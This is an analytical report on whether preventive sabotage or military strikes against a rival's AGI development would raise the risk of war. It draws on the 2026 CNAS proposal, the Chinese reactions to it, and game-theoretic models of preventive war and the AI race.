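# Whether preventive military action against advanced AI development raises the risk of conflict

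## What preventive action against AI means and who has proposed it

Preventive action against artificial intelligence (AI) means one state's use of force or sabotage to stop another from building an AI system that it expects to become dangerous. The idea comes from strategists and think tanks. Most of their writing concerns the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and whose companies build the most capable AI systems. Supporters see preventive action as a last resort against domination by a rival, or as a threat that would keep all countries from racing to build such a system. Opponents think it could start a war over a system that may never work.

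Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Definitions vary slightly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts a system as superintelligent when it exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. Delaney's definition fits this subject better than the general one, because no state would attack an AI system over abilities that don't matter strategically.

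A state can fear such a system years before anyone has built it, because the system could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In the usual account, this advantage comes from automating AI research. Once an AI system can do the work of the engineers who built it, its owner can run thousands of copies to improve the next system, so a lead of a few months may widen instead of closing. The same copies could search a rival's networks for flaws or design weapons. A state that waits for proof may then face a rival it can no longer stop. Promises would help little, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future power, which theorists of war call the commitment problem.

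Stokes doubts that any of this would be automatic. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and the system would have to do valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes writes that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI might shift the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, downstream political effects, and a large-scale loss of control over the AI, which could hurt the country that developed AGI first.

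### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack is force that a state uses because it believes the other side is about to attack. In June 1967 Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders had concluded that war was days away. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but Israel's belief makes the case pre-emptive. A preventive attack is force or sabotage used to stop a danger expected later, when no attack is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the textbook example. The reactor had not started up, and any Iraqi bomb was years away.

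Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably, which obscures the difference between them. A state that acts pre-emptively believes war is coming anyway and wants to strike first, while a state that acts preventively may start a war that would never have happened. Many lawyers accept some right to act against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a right to act against a distant danger.

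Almost all the military action discussed in the AI debate would be preventive, because training a model is not an attack. A strike would be preemptive if the state launching it believed its rival was about to use a finished system against it, for instance to disable its nuclear forces.

### From theft to air strikes

Theft is the mildest available action. A spy or hacker copies a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) or the methods behind it. The victim keeps its system, so theft narrows its lead without stopping its work. Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. An article from the news site Guancha, carried by the Chinese portal 中华网 (China.com) as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, quotes Stokes conceding that American intelligence has lacked the organisation for this kind of spying for decades.

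Hidden cyber sabotage disrupts AI development and works only while nobody notices it. An intruder might corrupt the training data or plant small faults in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the engineers blame their own mistakes. An open cyberattack, such as one that wipes storage or shuts down cooling, is noticeable, though the culprit may stay hidden for a while. The victim must then first establish who carried out the attack, which is called attribution, and an error could lead it to retaliate against the wrong country. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks of this sort "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which leaves open the possibility that they would.

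Covert physical sabotage requires someone with access to the target, such as an insider who damages equipment, an arsonist at a substation, or a supplier who tampers with chips before delivery. Killing or abducting researchers is more violent, even if it damages no equipment. In this report, "sabotage" means deliberate damage to a rival's AI project by cyber, covert or physical means short of open military attack. It includes everything from hidden cyberattacks to attacks on researchers.

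A strike is an open physical attack with military weapons, such as missiles, aircraft or drones. Data centres are large, fixed targets, and the newest have their own power supplies. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9-gigawatt power station. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. These examples are all American, so they don't show whether Chinese data centres are similar.

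The effects of an attack depend on its target. Bombing a data centre stops the training there at once, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere and continue training on other computers. Cutting the power idles the chips without destroying them, and may black out nearby towns. Destroying a chip plant takes longer to have an effect, because chips already in use keep running. A less destructive attack can also carry a greater risk of conflict, since a government might forgive the loss of an empty building sooner than the murder of its leading scientist.

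### Three questions about the risk of war

People who ask whether preventive action is dangerous often run three questions together.

The expectation of preventive action could make war more likely even if no such action is ever taken. A government that expects sabotage may hide its laboratories, hurry its project or put forces on alert, and its rival may read each step as a sign of bad intent. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The expectation could also make war less likely if it persuades a government to slow down.

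Whether an actual attack leads to a wider war depends on the type of action, whether it can be attributed, and the victim's means of retaliating. States have attacked one another's weapons programmes before, and those cases can help assess the risk.

Whether an attack raises the risk of conflict depends on how high the risk would be if the rival's project went ahead. CNAS warns that even without an attack, the race toward AGI and AGI's possible arrival could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster.

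A little arithmetic shows how the answers fit together. Suppose a state lets it be known that it is ready to attack. Let *a* be the chance that it does attack, *w* the chance that an attack grows into a wider war, and *n* the chance of war if it stays ready and never attacks. Let *b* be the chance of war if the rival's project simply goes ahead with nobody threatening it. Readiness to attack raises the overall risk of war when

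*a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × *n* > *b*.

In an invented example, the chance of attack is 10%, the chance that an attack spreads (*w*) is 30%, and the chance of war from the tension alone (*n*) is 8%. The total risk of war, the left side, is then about 10%. If an unthreatened project would carry a 5% risk of war (*b*), readiness to attack has doubled the danger. If it would carry 15%, readiness has cut the danger by about a third. So showing that an attack would probably end in war establishes that *w* is high, but not that the threat is a mistake. Pointing to a past attack that stayed limited shows only that *w* was low once, and provides no evidence about *n*. Most of the disagreement is about *n* and *b*, for which history provides the least evidence.

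A state might also accept a higher risk of war to avoid subjugation. That is a judgement about what is worth fighting for, and it doesn't affect whether preventive action raises the risk of conflict.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme at CNAS and a former national security official under Barack Obama, made the proposal that brought preventive action against AI into the newspapers. CNAS published it in a report on 27 August 2026. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, but assumes it is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China would face while both pursue it, when one is on the cusp, when only one has it and when both do. Stokes adds that these phases might blur if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. That is a serious problem for anyone planning a preventive attack, because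 there may be no clear moment to act. There may be no clear target either, because although Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, Stokes describes China's approach as a messy mix and thinks AGI might never become the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

The summary ends with nine recommendations, which do not include bombing. One is a scenario exercise to explore when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, to put AGI on their agenda, and to build a technically sophisticated way of tracking progress toward AGI.

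Wilkins quotes "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a passage on how a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. According to the Guancha article, the options in the report range from diplomacy and espionage to cyber and "kinetic" measures, meaning physical force, and include preventive strikes before China has AGI. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the French site Developpez.com quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

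Stokes went further at an online event on Thursday 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (i-Media), in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), distinguishes these remarks from the written recommendations, which few other outlets did. Setting intelligence requirements goes beyond an exercise, which tests a decision on paper, because it starts real preparation, but it still commits nobody to an attack.

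The South China Morning Post reported the event, and much of the later coverage drew on its story. The wording became stronger as the story spread. According to Wilkins's headline, Stokes said it was time to "consider" strikes. A week later, the headline of Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, phrased the idea as a command. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), whose title means "crazy proposal", told German readers that the United States should bomb the centres. None of the passages these outlets quote goes that far. Stokes asked Washington to prepare for a choice that might include bombing, and warned that bombing could bring general war. That can fairly be called planning with force among the options, but not advocacy of a strike.

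William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, rejected even that much. He said that attacking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be the height of recklessness and would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes largely agrees with him about what would follow an attack.

Chinese commentators also reacted to the planning itself. The fullest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, writing in a personal capacity in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). Hu wants China to treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He writes that it should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets on American soil, if necessary with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable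 nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu insists that the aim is to prevent war, because he thinks Washington might gamble on a strike if it believed China would not hit back.

Some other reactions were milder. The Guancha article on China.com called the idea reckless but noted that a think tank's report is not American policy, though it added that such talk still poisons the atmosphere. The Shanghai outlet 看看新闻全球眼 (Kankan News) featured a local AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributed the proposal to American anxiety. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media likened the proposal to terrorism, but it does not name an outlet.

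None of these commentators speaks for the Chinese government, and Hu notes that officials on both sides avoid such hypotheticals in public. Still, the published exchange is a small example of a security dilemma: an American analyst recommended an exercise, and within ten days a prominent Chinese commentator was using it to argue for more warheads. Judging Stokes fairly requires distinguishing planning from advocacy, but the distinction did little to reassure Hu because, Hu wrote, Stokes had served in government and might return to it. Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, i-Media reported, citing Reuters.

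### The other main positions

Others were already debating preventive action when Stokes wrote. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Delaney examines, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They think this threat could keep the peace, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, called in 2023 for an international ban that governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary.

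Other proposals seek to lower the stakes of AI competition. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race or restricting it. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presents a case for restraint on the grounds that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and China's pursuit of AI dominance is therefore not an existential threat. If that is right, the main motive for a preventive attack disappears.

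Some favor reassurance, meaning measures that lower a rival's fear of being attacked or dominated, which a leading state could offer on its own. Some want agreements to limit AI development, with verification that each party is doing what it promised. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, addresses a question relevant to all these camps: whether the worst danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when no government can be sure how close its rival is to developing it.

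## Formal models of war and of the AI race

Governments usually know before they start a war that it will be costly. If two states could foresee how a war between them would probably end, both would gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war, and much of the later formal work on preventive attack builds on that article.

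Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting, and a costlier war widens that range. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of a war has to show why the two governments couldn't find or keep to a settlement in that range. It isn't enough to show that a government expected to gain from the war, or that no world authority existed to stop it.

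They may fail to find one because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Suppose a state doesn't know whether its opponent values a war at 30 or at 60, and thinks 30 is 70% likely. Fighting would again waste 20. If the state offers 60, its opponent always accepts, and the state keeps 40. If it offers 30, it has a 70% chance of keeping 70 and a 30% chance of a war worth 20 to it, for an average of 55. The low offer is therefore the better bet, despite the risk of war. Asking the opponent doesn't help, because a weak opponent would also claim to be strong. In an AI race, a government that is behind may exaggerate its progress to get better terms, and one that is ahead may play down its progress to avoid an attack.

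Governments that know everything about each other can still fail to keep a settlement because of the commitment problem, in which a rising state's promises won't bind it once it is stronger. Fearon points out that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept after its rival had grown stronger, even if it expects no later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated Gulf oil could have driven hard bargains with it. Similarly, a government that was certain its rival would never bomb or invade it might still attack to avoid living on terms that a rival with superintelligence could dictate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

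### When a declining state attacks

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something of value in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war, which settles the division permanently.

The stakes, now and in all later periods, have a total value of 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *q*₁ now and with a lower probability *q*₂ from the next period on. A war reduces its payoff by a fraction *c* of the stakes. It gives all later periods together a weight of δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, and the present period a weight of 1 − δ.

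If the declining state fights now, it can expect *q*₁ − *c*.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most everything today, which is worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, the rising state will concede only enough to prevent a war. That amount is the value of a war to the declining state at that point, *q*₂ − *c*, or nothing if that value is negative. Discounted to today, those later periods are worth δ × max(0, *q*₂ − *c*).

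The declining state therefore fights if

*q*₁ − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, *q*₂ − *c*).

In an illustrative case, a state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20%, and δ is 0.9. If war would cost the state a tenth of the stakes, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so it fights. If the rival has nuclear weapons and the expected cost of war rises to 0.55, fighting is worth only 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. Waiting is worth 0.1, because the state keeps today's share even though it can expect nothing afterwards, so it doesn't fight.

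The change comes at a cost of exactly 0.5. Below 0.2, a higher cost hardly matters, because it also weakens the state's later bargaining position, so both sides of the inequality fall together. Above 0.2, the state would have no later bargaining power left to lose, so each further rise in cost counts fully against fighting now. A moderately costly war therefore does little to deter a state that expects to lose its position anyway.

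Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism causes several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. Even with full information, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. A slow shift of the same total size is less likely to cause this breakdown, because the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time.

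The size of the shift needed for war depends on which state makes the offers. In the inequality above, the rising state makes them and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. With *c* at 0.1, a fall in the declining state's chances from 60% to just under 55% is enough for war, which seems too pessimistic. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes and δ is again 0.9, its chances have to fall from 60% to below 28% before it prefers to fight. If a war would destroy half the stakes or more, no shift in power is large enough. Real negotiations presumably lie somewhere between the two versions. The drop from 60% to 20% leads to war in both versions if war would destroy little, and in neither if it would destroy a great deal, so the effect of nuclear weapons in the example doesn't depend on which version is used.

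Powell also warns that better intelligence might not prevent such wars. In the 1930s Britain was uncertain how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions partly to find out. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more willing to fight because it was now more certain that concessions would not satisfy him. By the same reasoning, a government that learned exactly how close its rival was to superintelligence might be reassured, or might conclude that it had to attack at once.

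The result then depends on how far AI would shift power, which analysts disagree about widely, and on how costly a war would remain. On the second point, Fearon argues in a chapter of the Perry World House collection that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He argues that a disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test beforehand, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. If Fearon is right, *c* stays high, and war remains a bad choice for a state that is falling behind.

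The argument also affects the other side of the inequality, the value of waiting. The model assumes that once fighting would be worse for a declining state than conceding everything, the state accepts every demand and gets nothing. But a state that keeps its nuclear forces would surely resist some demands, such as those on its own territory, and a cautious rival might not make them. Waiting is then worth more than the 0.1 in the example.

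### Whether a limited strike pays

A government that considers bombing a data centre or wrecking a training run doesn't intend to start an all-out war, so it faces a different calculation. Let *s* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *L* the loss that success would avert, *e* the chance that the attack escalates into a wider war, and *W* the loss from that war. The attack pays only if

*s* × *L* > *e* × *W*.

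These numbers are again only illustrations. Suppose that what the two states are competing over is worth 100. A state can lose more than that in a war, because war also destroys things that were never in dispute. Suppose also that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project, and that stopping it would avert a loss of 40. The expected gain is 20. If the strike has a 20% chance of starting a war that might turn nuclear, and the loss from such a war is 150, the expected loss is 30 and the strike isn't worthwhile. If the worst plausible outcome is instead a regional war with conventional weapons and a loss of 60, the same 20% chance gives an expected loss of only 12, and the strike is worthwhile.

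With the nuclear figure, the chance of escalation would have to be below about 13% for the strike to be worthwhile. This assumes that a successful strike ends the project. If the rival rebuilds within two years, the strike averts only the loss from those two years. If that loss is 10 instead of 40, the chance of escalation has to be below about 3%. A larger attack, such as one on every major data centre and chip plant at once, would do more lasting damage, but the victim would also be more likely to treat it as the start of a war, so *s* and *e* tend to rise together. In these terms, Hu Xijin's call for China to promise retaliation on American soil is an attempt to raise Washington's estimates of *e* and *W*.

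An attack can pass this test and still make war more likely. The attack in the regional case is an example if the chance of war was well below 20% beforehand.

### When the rival's project is hard to observe

In the models above, power shifts on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. But a government chooses whether to start an AI project. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments that states choose in this way. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can observe the investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting the project, and the rival then has no reason to attack.

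Secrecy breaks this arrangement, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would gain 30 by completing a secret project and lose 60 if its rival discovered the project and attacked. The state can expect to gain from starting the project if the chance of discovery is below one third. The rival can work this out too. It would lose 40 if the project succeeded and 10 by attacking, so it gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 25%, even without evidence. At that threshold, three out of four such attacks would hit a state that had no project. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does also has less reason not to start one.

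The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the pattern well. The United States went to war on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

AI research is probably harder to judge from outside than a nuclear programme. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving ordinary customers or training a system that could transform the balance of power. Improvements in method are even harder to observe. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Because AI research is so hard to observe, Debs and Monteiro's result gives some support to her case for transparency. Powell's result counts against her case for speed, since it makes a rapid shift of power more dangerous than a slow one. A race that was both fast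 and opaque would combine the two conditions that lead to war in these models.

### Root's sequence of games

In these models of war, one side grows stronger while the other decides whether to attack, whereas in models of the AI race both sides usually choose at the same time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, published by RAND) presents a series of models of the AI race between the United States and China, adding one complication at a time.

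The first is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. In Root's version, each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it. Growth is highest if they cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither can gain by changing course alone. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other and 6 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 4. Sabotage therefore raises a country's payoff from 10 to 12 if its rival is peaceful, and from 4 to 6 if its rival sabotages it, so both sabotage and get 6 instead of 10.

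Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible. These make the competition fiercer. In the invented example, the country that held back might lose its independence instead of ending up with 4, while the saboteur's gain grows by the same amount.

According to the textbooks, repeating the game should help players cooperate. If two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can cooperate as long as the other does and punish any defection permanently. In the example, a country that breaks the peace gains 2 at once (12 instead of 10) but loses 4 in every later round (6 instead of 10). It keeps the peace if the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. If the players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. That removes the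 reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

Repetition makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, most likely because of the wonder weapons. A threat of future punishment works only if the victim will still be able to punish. Fearon made the same point with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat can't protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. Sabotage of an ordinary industry leaves the victim able to retaliate the next year. But if sabotage lets the attacker reach a decisive strategic advantage first, later retaliation may no longer matter, and each extra round before that point is another in which a side could be caught unprepared.

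The third complication, the pre-emptive strike, also adds to the instability in Root's model, as Fearon's bargaining range shows. In the earlier dispute, the two states disagree over something worth 100, and war costs each side 10. If the first state has a 70% chance of winning when it attacks first but only 45% when the other does, it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 60, because attacking would bring it 70 minus 10. The second state will refuse to leave it more than 55, because attacking first would hold the first state to 45, at a cost to the second of 10. No settlement satisfies both, even though both would prefer many settlements to war. In general, peace cannot hold by itself when the advantage of going first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

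Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, did not reason that one side would always have to attack. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other causes of war more dangerous. This also seems the more cautious reading of Root's game with pre-emptive strikes.

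Only the last addition has the opposite effect. Root includes risks that accumulate and affect both countries, such as AI misuse, systems that don't do what their makers intended, and the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate to keep AGI from spreading.

### How a shared danger can make restraint stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out how large a shared danger must be to have this effect. Their model has no sabotage. Two identical countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose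 the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, written here as *k*. This loss represents catastrophe in a broad sense, including conflict between great powers, so *k* already includes part of the risk of war.

The table below uses the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25. The first number in each pair is Country 1's expected payoff and the second is Country 2's.

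| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to baseline | 60, 60 at either cost | 30, 70 if *k* = 10; 10, 50 if *k* = 30 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 if *k* = 10; 50, 10 if *k* = 30 | 50, 50 if *k* = 10; 30, 30 if *k* = 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, the game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (70 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 30), so both accelerate and each gets 50. When the cost is 30, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (60 instead of 50) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (30 instead of 10). Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both equilibria.

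The switch happens when *k* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a country gains by accelerating alone. In this example, accelerating alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 20. Wonder weapons would make the dilemma harder to escape by enlarging *A* − *B*, while a greater danger of catastrophe makes it easier.

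Game theorists call the second situation a coordination game, and more specifically a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence is one. In their view, Americans are persuaded to race by the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but the same assumption implies that racing risks great-power conflict, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

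In the table, a country gains *k* − 20 by holding back if its rival does the same, and loses 20 by holding back if its rival doesn't. It therefore does better on average by holding back if the probability that its rival will hold back is above 20/*k*, as far as it can judge. With *k* at 30, that probability must be more than two thirds, a level of trust that would be hard for the United States and China to reach. With *k* at 100, it only has to be more than one fifth. However, both countries have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. If China took the risk of catastrophe seriously and the United States did not, the United States would still face a prisoner's dilemma, and China, knowing this, would accelerate as well.

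Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion from similar assumptions. Tan starts from the theory of investment under uncertainty, in which it is normally better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain and the investment can't be undone. The United States and China are not waiting, and Tan argues that this is because a disaster caused by AGI would fall on both countries whoever deployed it, so neither can protect itself by letting the other go first.

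A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 10, and there is only a 30% chance that it goes safely. Otherwise, both countries are ruined, and each loses 200. The country that deploys first can expect 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 − 10 = −120. The country that lets its rival go first can expect −140, since it faces the same risk of ruin and wins nothing. Deploying first is therefore better by 20, despite the large expected loss. If ruin were ten times worse, the difference would still be 20, because the expected loss from ruin is the same whichever country deploys first. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and infers that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race, because they would not reduce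 the value of winning.

A greater danger of ruin can even speed up the race by increasing the pressure to deploy. Tan notes that an actor may believe its own safety work is better than its rival's. If the rival's system in the example had only a 20% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first would be worth −160, and deploying would now be better by 40.

The two models differ over what restraint achieves. In Abraham and colleagues' model, neither country bears the cost of catastrophe if both hold back. Every outcome in which either country accelerates carries that cost, so it also cancels out once a country knows that its rival is accelerating. In Tan's model, each country compares going first with going second, as though someone is bound to deploy. If both could wait, each would get zero in the example, far better than −120. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on each country expecting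 the other not to wait, and it is weaker wherever a country can check that its rival is waiting.

Tan gives two ways to avoid this outcome. The loser of the race could receive a worthwhile share of the benefits, or the country that deploys AGI could bear a large enough part of the damage itself. In the example, the second country's share would have to be worth more than about 67, or the first would have to expect an extra penalty of about 29 if its system failed. Such a penalty is hard to imagine between great powers, since no court could impose it on the United States or China, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect it. Sharing the benefits requires a promise that the winner might later break. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that the gains from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage could outweigh even substantial commitments.

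Abraham and colleagues also let their countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. In such a round each country earns *C* from ordinary AI if both keep to baseline and *D* if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. Suppose both follow the rule of holding back until the other accelerates, and accelerating for ever after that. Restraint lasts if

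*k* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the safety from catastrophe and the better returns from mutual restraint that a country loses by breaking the arrangement. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival reacts. Suppose the shared loss is only 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and *C*, *D* and *F* are 3, 2 and 4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.8, so restraint holds. If the chance is 60%, the left side is about 10.7 and the right side is 12.8, so restraint fails.

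So repetition can help sustain restraint here, unlike in Root's model, but only while AGI seems far off. Restraint would matter least during that early period. It would be harder to maintain as AGI got closer, when the rival's project would also be most tempting to attack.

This model can represent a threat of preventive attack as a penalty on acceleration. If a country that accelerated alone expected sabotage to lower its payoff in the dilemma from 70 to 55, it would do better to keep to baseline and get 60. In theory, a reliable threat therefore discourages acceleration just as a greater shared danger does. But the threat is reliable only if the rival can see who is accelerating, which secrecy makes difficult, and is willing to carry out an attack that may leave it worse off.

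### The assumed payoffs

All of these models depend on quantities whose values are assumed rather than measured. In the table, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *k* is 19 and a coordination game if *k* is 21, and nobody knows the value of *k* to within a factor of ten. The same is true of *q*₂ in the war condition and *e* in the test for a limited strike. Without making any error in the algebra, someone who believes that AGI would bring total dominance can choose numbers that make an attack rational, and someone who believes, as Fearon does, that nuclear deterrence will survive can choose numbers that make it absurd.

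The structure of the game is also an assumption, and Abraham and colleagues list several ways in which theirs might be wrong. The country that comes second might gain more than the first by cheaply copying its AI, in which case neither would have a reason to race. The United States and China might want different things, with the United States concentrating on the most advanced models while China tries to spread AI through its economy. They might have different information or move one after the other, and AGI might never arrive.

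Some of the omissions make war look less likely than it is. In all these models a state is a single rational actor that bears the full cost of its decisions. Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war and leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, though he describes the second kind of leader as very important in practice. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless would put a low *q*₂ into the inequality, and might attack to prevent a shift in power that was never going to happen.

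## Analysts' assessments of how likely a preventive attack is

Analysts have drawn on history and the technology itself to judge what the formal models had to assume. Patell and Guest note that authors' views on how likely preventive conflict is vary dramatically. Much of the disagreement is over whether a country with nuclear weapons could be safe if its rival had AGI and it did not.

### RAND's four variables

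In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether continued rapid progress toward AGI could tempt a state into war, either to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to its general rule, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will expose it to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to forestall its decline. Four variables determine how strong the pressure to attack is.

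One factor is the expected shift in power: how large it will be, how fast it will come and how long it will last. In Fearon's condition for war, this corresponds to the fall in a declining state's chances of winning. A government has decades to respond with alliances, spying and its own investment if AGI adds two percentage points to a rival's annual economic growth, but almost no time if AGI will let the rival disable the government's nuclear forces within months.

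The effectiveness of the available attacks matters too. A government that fears AGI but has no way to stop it gains nothing by attacking.

The costs include retaliation, escalation, lost trade and the anger of allies. They differ greatly between a hidden cyberattack and a missile strike.

The remaining factor is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether through war or excessive demands in peacetime. In the decades around 1900, the United States overtook Britain, first in industry and later at sea. Britain didn't attack, partly because its leaders didn't expect the Americans to use that power against them. Few American or Chinese officials are as confident about each other's intentions.

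According to RAND, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop and adopt AGI.

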